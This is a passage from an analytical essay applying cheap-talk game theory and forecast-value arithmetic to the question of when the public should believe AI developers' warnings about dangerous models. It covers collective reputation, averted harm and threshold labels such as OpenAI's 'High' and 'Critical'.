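So far each source has lost only its own credibility. But many people cannot tell the AI companies apart, or assume they are all much alike. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, shows how this can harm members of a group who have done nothing wrong. Because outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, they also judge members by the group's past behaviour. New members can suffer for their predecessors' behaviour long after those predecessors have left.

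In the running example, suppose the audience has 70% trust in each of two developers and thinks there is a 50% chance that they share a character, either both honest or both opportunist. Otherwise their characters are unrelated. If one developer raises a false alarm, trust in it falls to 32%. Trust in the other falls to 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 70% = 51%, although it has not said anything. When the second developer then gives its first warning, the audience puts the chance of danger at only 1.6% and ignores it. Because the example starts so close to the threshold, even a 10% chance of a shared character would be enough to make the audience ignore the second developer.

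Companies that share a reputation also have less reason to protect it. If five companies share one equally, a company that profits from a false alarm keeps all the profit but bears only a fifth of the lost trust. A careful company can do little about this unless the audience learns to tell it apart from the others.

The American car industry offers some evidence that group reputations can last. *Recovering from a bad reputation* (Nichols and Fournier, 1999) finds that the poor reputation of American cars in the early 1980s persisted. The quality of durable goods such as cars can remain uncertain throughout their lives. AI warnings may be even harder to judge, since a car's owner at least finds out whether the car breaks down.

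### Why averted harm looks like a false alarm

The calculations above mostly assume that the public eventually learns whether a warning was true. Often it will not, because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. After a developer restricts a model, the public sees no disaster whether the model was dangerous or harmless.

Programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 problem, which arose because much old software stored years as two digits. When 1 January 2000 passed with little trouble, many people concluded that the fears had been exaggerated, although the repairs were one reason so little went wrong.

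An audience that reasons correctly will not treat a lack of evidence as proof of a false alarm. In the running example, trust falls to 33% if the truth never comes out, compared with 32% after a proven false alarm. The two figures are close because most warnings concern harmless systems. But the lack of evidence does the most harm to a source whose warning was true, because public proof would have left trust at 68% and the audience would have heeded the next warning.

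The loss is different if the audience fears that the source is incompetent. Proof that an alarm was true would then raise trust from 70% to 91%, but without proof trust stays at about 70%. So a competent source could prevent many disasters without building a better reputation than a source that guesses.

An audience usually learns that a warning was true only if it ignores the warning and the harm occurs. But if one company withholds a model as too dangerous and a rival releases a similar one without restrictions, the effects of that release are evidence of whether the warning was true. The evidence is imperfect, because the two models may differ and defenders may have used the warning to prepare.

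### New audiences, new staff and visible accidents

A bad reputation only matters to people who know about it. A newly elected government, or a country that had mostly ignored AI, might start again with 70% trust and heed the next warning. But opportunists would regain that trust too. In Morris's model, if a new listener cannot see what happened in the first round, a biased adviser has no reason to hold back in that round and always says 1.

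Staff changes can also help, if outsiders notice them. Suppose there is a 20% chance between releases that new people take over a developer's warnings, and that the audience would have 70% trust in them. With no other evidence, trust of 32% rises to 39% after one release and passes the required 67% after twelve, which is slow for a company whose models become more dangerous with every release.

Occasional changes of ownership can also give a company a lasting reason to be careful. Wolitzky describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which customers cannot tell whether a firm is competent, and new owners may replace the old ones at any time. If effort is not too burdensome, a competent firm can keep working hard because customers never become completely sure that it is competent. If new owners take over every period, customers can learn nothing about the present firm from past performance,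 and the incentive disappears.

The kind of evidence that reaches the audience determines whether a source with a poor reputation keeps trying. In a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, which Wolitzky also describes, a firm invests in quality that customers observe only occasionally. If customers learn only from breakdowns, a firm with a poor reputation stops investing, and after a breakdown it never invests again. A firm with a poor reputation has the strongest reason to invest when customers learn only from successes that a bad firm could not have had, because one success restores its reputation completely. A developer whose false alarms become public but whose true warnings never do is closer to the first case, and has little reason to pay for the careful testing that would improve its warnings.

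An accident that everyone can see is the strongest correction, but it may do little to restore trust in the source that predicted it. If the audience still suspects that the source is an opportunist who always warns, a true alarm lowers trust from 32% to 30%. But the accident can raise the prior. If people now think that 1.6% of new systems are dangerous instead of 1%, the next warning implies a risk of just over 2%, even from a source with 30% trust, and people take precautions again.

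## Theory: what it costs to ignore a true warning

Under babbling, a receiver ignores the developer and has only its prior to decide what to do about each new system. In the running example, danger has a probability of 1%, the harm is 1,000 and precaution costs 20. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is less than the cost of precaution, so the receiver does nothing and loses 10 per system on average. A receiver that always knew the truth would take precautions only on dangerous systems, at an average cost of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per system.

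Babbling therefore increases the receiver's average loss by 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 per system. For 99 systems in 100, the receiver loses nothing, because doing nothing was right. For the remaining one, it suffers 1,000 of harm that it could have prevented for 20, so ignoring a true warning increases its loss by 980.

The average of 9.8 is also the most the receiver should pay per system to learn the truth another way, such as by running its own tests.

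### A ceiling on the average loss

Meteorologists have long used the same arithmetic to work out what a weather forecast is worth. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers a user who knows only how often bad weather occurs. That user's average expense is the smaller of pL and c, while a user with perfect forecasts pays pc. The loss from babbling is the difference:

loss = min(pL, c) − pc.

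The first term cannot exceed c, because the receiver can always take precautions at cost c. The loss is therefore at most c − pc, or c(1 − p). The table shows the loss at several priors, with c = 20 and L = 1,000 as before.

| Prior | Best action under babbling | Cost under babbling | Cost with full information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1% | Nothing | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
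| 2% | Either | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 5% | Precautions | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 50% | Precautions | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The loss comes from missed dangers below the 2% threshold and from precautions on harmless systems above it, where the receiver takes precautions on every system. If the public already considers AI systems dangerous enough to restrict, it stays just as safe when developers babble, but it restricts harmless systems unnecessarily because no developer can credibly tell it which ones are harmless.

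The ceiling does not depend on the size of the harm. If L were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a receiver with a prior of 1% would take precautions on every system without any warning from the developer, and its loss from babbling would be 19.8 instead of 9.8. But this holds only if the prior is correct and precautions work.

### Mistaking an empty warning for good news

Losses can be much larger if the receiver takes an uninformative warning to mean that there is no danger. Such a warning should leave the receiver's prior unchanged.

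Suppose evidence from other sources, such as outside tests and past accidents, supports a 5% chance of danger. The receiver should then take precautions whatever the developer says. It loses 20 by doing so, which is 19 more than it would lose on average with full information. But suppose the receiver is so tired of sales talk that it acts as if the chance were 1%. It then takes no precautions and loses 50 on average, which is 49 more than with full information. Babbling accounts for 19 of that extra 49, and the receiver's mistake accounts for the other 30.

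The ceiling does not apply to this kind of mistake. If the harm is 100,000, a receiver that puts the chance of danger at 1% still takes precautions, but one that has concluded there is no danger loses almost 5,000 per system.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports an experiment showing that weak evidence for a claim can make people doubt it. Participants judged whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average, after a contestant who would earn a reward if they answered "longer" showed them one of the sticks. Two-thirds of the 723 participants expected such a contestant to show the best evidence available. When these participants saw a stick only slightly longer than five inches, they leaned towards "shorter", with an average rating of about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants' average stayed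 at about 50.

The suspicious participants in that game reasoned well, because the contestant had to show a real stick and would presumably have shown a longer one if there had been one. Similarly, a developer that publishes weak test results may have nothing better. That inference fails if the developer withheld its best evidence for security reasons, such as to avoid showing criminals how to carry out an attack. It also fails for a bare statement that a model is dangerous, because a developer can say that just as easily about a harmless model.

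### How many false alarms are tolerable

The honest source from the first section warns about 90% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. A receiver that heeds it pays for precautions after every warning and suffers the full harm from every danger the source misses. With h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the expected cost is

c × [ph + (1 − p)f] + L × p(1 − h) = 20 × 0.207 + 1,000 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1.

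*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same expression, divided by L, to value road-ice forecasts. Ignoring the source costs 10, so heeding it saves about 4.9, half of what perfect information would save.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of danger after a warning | Expected cost if heeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 4.3% | 5.1 |
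| 40% | 2.2% | 9.1 |
| 45% | 2.0% | 10.1 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 13.1 |

Heeding stops being worthwhile when its cost reaches 10. This happens when the probability of danger after a warning falls to c/L, so warnings are worth heeding as long as

f < h × p/(1 − p) × (L − c)/c = 0.9 × 1/99 × 49 ≈ 45%.

At that limit, 49 warnings in every 50 concern harmless systems. Even below the limit, each additional percentage point on the false-alarm rate adds about 0.2 to the expected cost, while each additional point on the hit rate removes only about 0.1. The honest source would therefore do better to become somewhat stricter if it lost fewer than two points of hits for every point of false alarms it avoided.

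Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this analysis to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and that a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each. Since precaution costs $60 and the loss is $600, the boy should call out whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and as many as 90% of his alarms may then prove false. The villagers lose patience when about 67% have. (Roulston and Smith call this share of warnings the "false alarm rate". For the honest source it is 96%.)

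They suggest the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. A forecaster who knows that people respond less after false alarms may do better to warn less often. In their simplest model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If precautions are cheap relative to the loss, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather.

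Suppose a source stricter than the honest one in the running example warns about 50% of dangerous systems and 2% of harmless ones. One in five of its warnings is true, against one in 23 of the honest source's. If receivers heeded every warning, the stricter source would be slightly worse, with an expected cost of 5.5. But if they heeded 90% of its warnings and only half of the honest source's, the expected cost would be 5.9 with the stricter source and 7.6 with the honest one.

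A strict warning threshold helps much less when danger is rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith find that even the best threshold cuts expected cost by less than 5% in this case, because the forecaster is hardly ever confident enough to satisfy such an audience. They also assume, rather than measure, how false alarms affect compliance, and describe the real relationship as poorly understood.

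They recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to users, who know their own costs. This would suit AI developers too, since a hospital and a games company may need to act at very different probabilities. But people may still take a probability as a prediction that the event will happen. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy states his estimate exactly, and the villagers call him an alarmist when no wolf appears.

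### Waiting for visible harm

If people believe warnings again only after they see harm, the damage from lost credibility is the harm done before they react. The amount depends on how the harm arrives.

Suppose a dangerous system causes its 1,000 of harm evenly over a year, and people notice and take precautions after three months. They lose 250 to harm and 20 to precautions, which is 250 more than if they had taken precautions at the start. Averaged over all systems, the loss from waiting for visible harm is 0.01 × 270 = 2.7. Heeding the honest source would raise the average loss to about 4.4 because most of its warnings lead to needless precautions, and this holds even if people notice the dangers it misses after three months of harm. Waiting has the lower average loss as long as people react before about 440 of the 1,000 is done.

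If the harm happens all at once, as it might in an attack on a power grid, waiting leads to the full loss of 10 per system, and heeding the source leads to a loss of 5.1. Harm that grows quickly is easier to underestimate. If it doubles every month for ten months, only 3% of the total occurs in the first five months and half occurs in the last month. People who see little damage at first may conclude that waiting is safe when most of the harm is about to occur.

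A developer's lost credibility matters most for sudden dangers and for dangers whose effects stay hidden until late. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher, expects that if AI progress is gradual, people will come to see the danger from what existing systems can do. Warnings would then be less necessary. If progress speeds up sharply, the harm may come soon after the first convincing sign.

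Tests of AI systems can reveal danger before it does harm, but they can also detect it late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests as giving a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level of danger, the probability that they miss a system x units past a danger threshold is e^(−kx). With k = 1, they miss 37% of systems one unit past the threshold and 14% of those two units past it. Less sensitive tests therefore let capabilities advance further before anyone notices. Bova and colleagues argue that competition between developers and uncertainty about how capabilities will develop both worsen this delay.

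Preparations that cost little are worth making before anyone knows whether a warning is true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability costs substantially more than building evaluations for it too early. In the running example, suppose a preparation costs 2 and would avert 300 of the 1,000 in losses if the danger is real. It is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds 2/300, or about 0.7%. A receiver with a prior of 1% should therefore prepare, even if it ignores every warning.

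### What it costs to heed false warnings

In the two-state model, heeding a developer that warns about every system costs twice as much as ignoring it. How much that matters depends on what the precautions involve. A few weeks of extra testing might cost little, but a long delay to a useful technology could cost a lot. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) says AI could increase economic output by several orders of magnitude, and that regulation could delay this.

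Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates what customers would give up if a leading AI company slowed down to do more safety research. Under one such policy in his scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8%, from 75% at full speed. These figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan does not convert lives and services into a common unit.

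His figures can still show how confident a receiver would need to be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that his scenario is right, and that otherwise there is no danger. The policy then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 × 67, or about 1.3 percentage points. Giving up 13% of five years' services would be justified only if the catastrophe were at least about ten times as bad as losing all of those services.

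Many economists would put the loss far higher than that if everyone's life were at stake. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. A precaution that cost 1% of one year's output and removed the whole danger would therefore be worthwhile if the risk of death were above about one in 10,000. Jones adds that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

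Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he models, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, this is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). The result depends on how effectively the spending reduces risk, and it supports funding safety research more directly than it supports halting a particular model.

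Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If the loss from delay were 200 instead of 20 in the running example, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the honest source's warnings, at 4.3%, would not justify delay. Counting future generations would increase the loss from extinction and so lower the threshold. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's abstract, as given in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends, for many sets of assumptions, moving quickly to the capability and then pausing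 briefly before full deployment.

False warnings can also entrench the companies that give them. Suppose the precaution is a licence that only large developers can afford. It costs society 20 at first and then 5 a year in higher prices and lost competition, and the licence holders successfully lobby to keep it for ten years. The total cost is 70, so the threshold is 7% and the tolerable false-alarm rate falls from 45% to about 12%. The honest source's warning would therefore justify a month of tests but not this licence. Precautions that expire unless renewed limit this cost.

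### Disputed numbers, weak precautions and irreversible harm

People who disagree about AI rarely agree on p or L, so they may disagree about whether to heed a developer even if they agree about its honesty. With a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%, the tolerable false-alarm rate is only about 4%. Someone with that prior would be right to ignore the honest source unless it raised far fewer false alarms. People who argue over whether a company is raising false alarms may really disagree about how likely the danger is.

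Uncertainty about p does not by itself justify using the lowest estimate. If half of a group of equally credible experts estimate 0.1% and half estimate 10%, the average is about 5%, and a receiver that wants to minimize expected loss should take precautions. It is hard to decide which experts are equally credible, especially when some work for developers.

Precautions that only partly work raise the threshold because, as Richardson shows, the receiver should compare the cost of acting with only the loss that acting can prevent. If precautions avert 60% of the harm, the threshold is 20/600, or 3.3%, and the honest source's warning still justifies them. The warning no longer justifies them if they avert less than about 46%. The cost of babbling is also lower when precautions are weak, because knowing the truth would prevent less harm. At 60% effectiveness and a prior of 1%, that cost is 5.8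 per system instead of 9.8.

For AI, the effectiveness of safety research may be harder to estimate than the danger. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator's limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17 months even if all computing power went to safety. The regulator can allow 30 months before a rival might catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive it is.

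Expected values are also less useful when losses cannot be reversed. A government that loses an average of 9.8 per decision over thousands of small decisions can plan for that loss, but one that faces a single decision about a possible catastrophe will suffer either no loss or the full loss. Richardson notes that risk-averse users, who are probably the majority, take precautions at lower probabilities than c/L.

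A large enough L makes warnings useless for a different reason, which is that the receiver would take every precaution whatever the source did. If L were 1,000,000, the threshold would be 0.002%, well below the 0.13% probability of danger that remains even when the honest source is silent. A receiver that regards any possibility of extinction as intolerable is in this position, and it also has to explain why it ignores the possibility that delay could be catastrophic.

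A temporary limit can avoid some of this difficulty. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who learns about a technology both by letting companies expand it and by waiting, but who cannot undo an expansion. In their model, a cap on how fast a company can expand, revised as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned. Slowing down is valuable because it preserves the option to stop. If delay reduces the benefits by 3 in the running example, a pause is worthwhile as long as it has at least a 31% chance of revealing whether the system is dangerous.

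## Theory: messages that could restore belief

A developer with gains of g_D = 26 and g_S = −4 can be stuck in a babbling equilibrium even though both sides would prefer honest warnings. It might try to escape by saying something it has never said before, such as "this time it is real". The audience then has to interpret a message it did not expect. Equilibrium refinements, the tests game theorists use to rule out implausible equilibria, mostly concern how audiences interpret such unexpected messages.

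### Why ordinary refinements leave babbling in place

Economists developed most equilibrium refinements for games with costly signals. Under a well-known one, the intuitive criterion (Cho and Kreps, 1987), the receiver does not attribute a surprising act to a sender that could only lose by it. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) explains why such rules have no effect on cheap talk.

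Suppose the developer has always issued the same stock warning and has never said "this time it is real". In another equilibrium, it picks one of the two phrases at random, whatever its system is like. The new phrase is then equally likely whether the system is harmless or dangerous, so hearing it leaves the probability of danger at 1%, and the receiver still does nothing. The outcome is unchanged, but the phrase is no longer unexpected, so a rule about unexpected messages doesn't apply to it. The same construction works for every sentence the developer has never used. Chen and colleagues conclude that the standard refinements cannot rule out any cheap-talk outcome.

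The trick treats words as arbitrary noises. Real audiences know what "this time it is real" means, even if they don't believe it.

### Statements that only truthful senders want to make

Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) assumes that the two sides share a language, so the literal meaning of an unexpected statement is clear and the only question is whether to believe it. Farrell calls such a statement a neologism, even if its words are ordinary, because nobody uses it in the equilibrium being examined. His test for whether to believe a neologism has four steps.

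1. Take an equilibrium and note what each type of sender gets in it. In the two-state model, the types are developers with dangerous systems and developers with harmless ones.
2. Imagine that the sender makes a new statement, "I am one of the types in the set K."
3. Work out what the receiver would do if it believed exactly that. It would rule out every type outside K, keep the relative probabilities of the rest, and choose its best action.
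4. The statement is credible if every type in K would gain from that action, compared with the equilibrium, and no type outside K would.

If somebody can make a credible statement of this kind, Farrell rejects the equilibrium. If nobody can, the equilibrium is neologism-proof.

Under babbling, the receiver in the running example takes no precautions. If it believed the statement "this system is dangerous", it would take precautions, and the developer would gain g_D if its system were dangerous or g_S if it were harmless. The results differ for the three developers from the two-state model.

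| g_S | g_D | Who gains if the receiver believes "this system is dangerous" | Does babbling pass the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26 | Only developers with dangerous systems | No |
| 4 | 34 | Every developer | Yes |
| −4 | −1 | Nobody | Yes |

With the gains in the top row, a developer with a harmless system would lose 4 by saying this, so the receiver can infer that whoever says it has a dangerous system. Babbling therefore fails the test, and the honest equilibrium passes because no new statement would make anyone better off. With the gains in the middle row, a developer with a harmless system would say it too, and with those in the bottom row, no developer wants to say it.

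The statement that breaks babbling can be a reassurance rather than a warning. If the prior were 5%, the receiver would take precautions whatever it heard. A developer with gains of 26 and −4 could then escape babbling by saying "this system is harmless", because only developers with harmless systems would want the receiver to skip precautions.

An audience seldom knows g_S for certain. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer has gains of 26 and −4, and a 30% chance that it is an opportunist with gains of 34 and 4. Opportunists with harmless systems would now also like the audience to believe "this system is dangerous", so the statement fails. A stranger one passes: "either this system is dangerous, or we are the kind of company that profits when you think so." This is true of exactly the developers that want to make it. An audience that believes it puts the chance of danger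 at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3%,

which is enough for precautions. No company would publish that sentence, but a shrewd audience can hear an ordinary warning as if it meant this. The argument works until the chance that the developer is an opportunist reaches about 49%.

### Where Farrell's test rejects too much

The test works less well when danger comes in degrees. In the worked example, where severity ranges from 0 to 1 and the bias is b = 0.1, the developer says "low" when severity is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver responds to "low" with precaution of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A developer whose system has a severity of 0.9 would like precaution of 1.0, so it wants a stronger word than "high".

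Suppose a developer says "the severity is above 0.63". A receiver that believed this would choose the midpoint of 0.63 and 1, about 0.82. A developer whose system is exactly at the cut wants 0.73, halfway between 0.65 and 0.82, so it is indifferent between those two choices. Only developers with more severe systems prefer 0.82 to what they would get with the existing messages. The new statement is therefore credible, and Farrell's test rejects the most informative equilibrium available.

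Chen and colleagues report that when this example has several equilibria, none passes the test. Iwata, in *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibility*, credits the finding to Farrell. The test can even reject the only equilibrium. At b = 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium, but it fails the test because the message "the severity is above 0.27" is credible by Farrell's definition. The same happens at any bias from 1/4 up to 1/2. In such cases the test shows that the present pattern is unstable, but not what will replace it.

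The test does not always favour openness either. Farrell and Rabin describe a game in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals it, Rayco hires her for that task, which is worth 2 to her and 5 to Rayco. If she keeps it to herself, Rayco's best choice is to hire her as a manager who picks the task, which is worth 3 to each of them. In one equilibrium she always reveals the task, but this equilibrium collapses if she can say "I won't tell you until you hire me" and be understood. A developer that gains more from vague alarm than from details is in a similar position.

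Follow-up questions can also undermine a credible message, as *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2006) shows. In one example, the sender may be of type a, b or c, and every type gets 1 under babbling. If the receiver believed "I am a or b", types a and b would get 2 and c would get −1, so the statement is credible. But a receiver that believes it will ask which one. Types a and b would then answer honestly and get 4. Type c could get 3 by giving either answer, so it would also want to say "I am a or b", and the statement would no longer be credible. The receiver would do better if it could promise not to ask. In another example, further questions help the receiver learn more, so a regulator can't assume that asking more questions always helps or always hurts.

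### Other tests of credibility

Rabin's *Communication between rational agents* (1990) starts from habits instead of equilibria. People tend to tell the truth and believe what others say, but they check whether the incentives make this sensible. In the two-state model, this gives the same result as Farrell's test. With gains of 26 and −4, "dangerous" and "harmless" each get the developer what it wants when true, so the receiver can take both messages literally.

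Peeters and Potters (1999), in *Sender-Receiver Games*, point out that Rabin's strict standard counts a message as credible only if believing it leads to the best possible action for every type it mentions. They object that two sides who would both gain from a message may have good reason to send and believe it even if it doesn't meet this standard. At a bias of 0.1, for example, the message "low" leads to precaution of 0.15 for every developer with a severity below 0.3, but those developers want anything from 0.1 to 0.4, so the message fails Rabin's standard even though it is true and useful. This helps explain why, as Chen and colleagues note, Rabin's approach eliminates none of the equilibria in the worked example, including babbling.

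*Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1990) lets the sender make more elaborate statements, called announcements. A developer might say, "We would call a system of one kind dangerous and a system of another kind harmless, and this one is dangerous." The receiver can then judge the whole plan as well as the claim. The paper proposes three versions of the test, which differ in strength. The middle version has the same problem as Farrell's test, because it rejects every equilibrium in the worked example when there are several. The weakest version is more useful because, as *Coordination and weak announcement proofness* (Conlon, 1997) shows, in simple sender-receiver games it usually selects the equilibrium that is better for everybody than all the others, if there is one.

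Chen and colleagues avoid rejecting every equilibrium by using a much less demanding condition, "no incentive to separate" (NITS). It applies only to the lowest type, here a developer whose system has a severity of 0. An equilibrium passes if this developer does at least as well in it as it would if the receiver knew the severity was 0.

The developer with severity 0 wants precaution of b. Under babbling the receiver chooses 0.5, which misses the developer's ideal by |0.5 − b|. If the receiver knew the truth it would choose 0, which misses by b. Babbling therefore passes only if

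|0.5 − b| ≤ b, which means b ≥ 1/4.

So babbling fails NITS exactly when b is below 1/4, which is also when a more informative equilibrium exists. At b = 0.1, a developer with a harmless system gets 0.4 too much precaution under babbling, so it would rather reveal that the system is harmless and get 0.1 too little. In the two-message equilibrium it gets a precaution level of 0.15, which is only 0.05 too much, so it would not gain by revealing this. At b = 0.05, where three messages are possible, babbling and the two-message equilibrium both fail and only the three-message equilibrium passes. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a regularity condition this example meets, only the equilibrium with the most distinguishable messages passes NITS.

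In this model, then, an alarmist industry escapes babbling by identifying its most harmless systems. When the receiver treats every system as moderately dangerous, the developer with the least to fear from the truth suffers most. If developers instead prefer too little precaution, the one with the most severe system would be the first to want the receiver to know the truth, because at a small bias, precaution of 0.5 is far less than it wants.

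NITS assumes that the lowest type could make itself known, but doesn't explain how. Chen and colleagues still give several reasons to take the condition seriously. One is that real populations probably include a few senders who always tell the truth and a few receivers who take everything literally. As these people become very rare, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy NITS, provided the other senders never use a lower message for a more severe system than for a milder one.

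### How a habit of listening could start

The tests so far assume that people reason carefully about each other's motives. Evolutionary arguments, such as one Blume, Kim and Sobel made in 1993, are instead about which habits would spread if people copied whatever worked.

Under babbling, listeners lose nothing by being willing to heed a message that nobody sends, so some may drift into that willingness by accident. A developer might then try a new phrase, such as "this time it is real". If the gain from being heeded is 26 for developers with dangerous systems and −4 for those with harmless ones, only the developers with dangerous systems profit from the phrase. Listeners who heed it therefore do well, and other listeners copy them. If both gains are positive, developers with harmless systems use the phrase too, and listeners soon learn to ignore it.

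This process selects informative outcomes most reliably when the two sides' interests coincide. Chen and colleagues say it has limited power in the severity model, because developers with different systems want different equilibria. It may also take a long time, because an audience's responses have little chance to drift when it hears only a handful of important warnings in a decade.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, show how much a modest agreement about language can achieve. They assume that messages have an agreed order that both sides respect. In the two-state model, a developer therefore never warns about harmless systems while staying silent about dangerous ones, and the receiver never takes precautions after silence while taking none after a warning.

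With gains of 26 and −4, a developer never does worse by being honest than by always warning or never warning, and it does better if the receiver listens. A receiver that works this out expects honesty and therefore listens. The argument depends on the agreed order, because honesty would backfire if the receiver took each message to mean its opposite. If the gains are 34 and 4, the same reasoning shows that always warning is the developer's safest policy, so the receiver ignores its warnings.

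Gordon and colleagues prove that in the severity model, under the same regularity condition, repeated reasoning of this kind leaves only the equilibrium with the most distinguishable messages. Blume's *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) similarly starts from the existing meanings of words and follows a chain of best replies to what he calls a language equilibrium. Unlike a neologism-proof equilibrium, a language equilibrium exists in every sender-receiver game.

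### Focal messages and threshold labels

Even if an informative equilibrium exists, a developer and its audience have to agree on which words convey the information. In problems like this, which Thomas Schelling studied in 1960, people may choose a focal point, an option they expect others to think of too. In his best-known example, people have arranged to meet in New York but forgotten to say where, and many would go to Grand Central Station.

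Farrell and Rabin think economists overrate focal points, since people who need to coordinate can usually talk and reach an agreement that suits their situation better than a focal point would. But a developer with a history of empty warnings has lost that option. Its audience has to guess which of its many statements deserves attention, and the developer has to guess which one the audience will pick. A focal message can solve this problem if its plain meaning, its history, or how rarely the developer uses it makes it stand out clearly enough.

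Rarity can help because an audience can count how often a company uses a label even when it can't check a single use. If a label covers a share s of all systems and its hit rate is h, a labelled system is dangerous with probability

p × h / s.

With p = 1% and h = 90%, a labelled system has a 2% chance of being dangerous if the company labels 45% of systems, and an 18% chance if it labels 5%. Labelling fewer systems makes the label more informative only if the company chooses them well. If it labelled a random 5% of systems, h would also be 5%, and a labelled system would be no more likely to be dangerous than any other. Weather services use the same idea when they reserve a top tier of warnings for extreme events.

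AI developers have built vocabularies of this kind. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", and Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

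These labels have some of the features the theory recommends. They come in a fixed order, and a company that defines each one in advance has done something close to making an announcement in the sense of Matthews and colleagues. Anthropic's decision not to apply CB-2 also matters, because a label applied to every model would carry no information. How much that decision should reassure people depends on whether they suspect the company of exaggerating dangers or of avoiding its own restrictions.

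A label becomes less exact when companies apply it as a precaution. If "High" covers models that may have a capability as well as models that do, more harmless models will carry the label. That can still be the right policy when missed dangers do far more harm than needless precautions, but the audience has to know whether the company means that a model has the capability or only that it may.

### How a label loses its force

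A stronger label can be credible when it is introduced and still lose its meaning later. Suppose the developer with a bias of 0.1 introduces "extreme" for systems with a severity above 0.63. Since "high" now covers only the range from 0.30 to 0.63, the receiver lowers its response to "high" from 0.65 to 0.47. A developer whose system has a severity of 0.6 wants precaution of 0.7. It was content with "high" before, but now it prefers to say "extreme", because the response of 0.82 is closer to what it wants than 0.47.

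In each round of the table, the receiver adjusts to how developers currently use the three words, and developers then choose again.

| Round | "Low" | "High" | "Extreme" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.63 | Above 0.63 |
| 1 | Below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.54 | Above 0.54 |
| 3 | Below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.42 | Above 0.42 |
| 6 | Never used | Below 0.33 | Above 0.33 |
| Eventually | Never used | Below 0.30 | Above 0.30 |

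By the end, "extreme" means what "high" used to mean, "high" means what "low" used to mean, and nobody says "low". The receiver has learned nothing extra from the third word. Gordon and colleagues find that, in general, when senders want more action than receivers do, only the highest messages stay in use. In *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues also saw established meanings deteriorate in laboratory games.

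Each developer in this example moves up a category only when the one below stops getting the response it wants, and none tells an outright lie about a harmless system. Only two labels can keep separate meanings at a bias of 0.1, but three can at 0.05, so a new top label could survive there alongside the other two. If an industry keeps needing stronger labels, its audience should therefore suspect that the developers' interests differ too much from the audience's for the existing scale to work. Adding another level won't fix that, but a penalty for misusing the label or an outside check on it might.

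With only two states and a positive g_S, no label can keep its force, because developers with harmless systems gain by using it.

### Comparisons that stay credible

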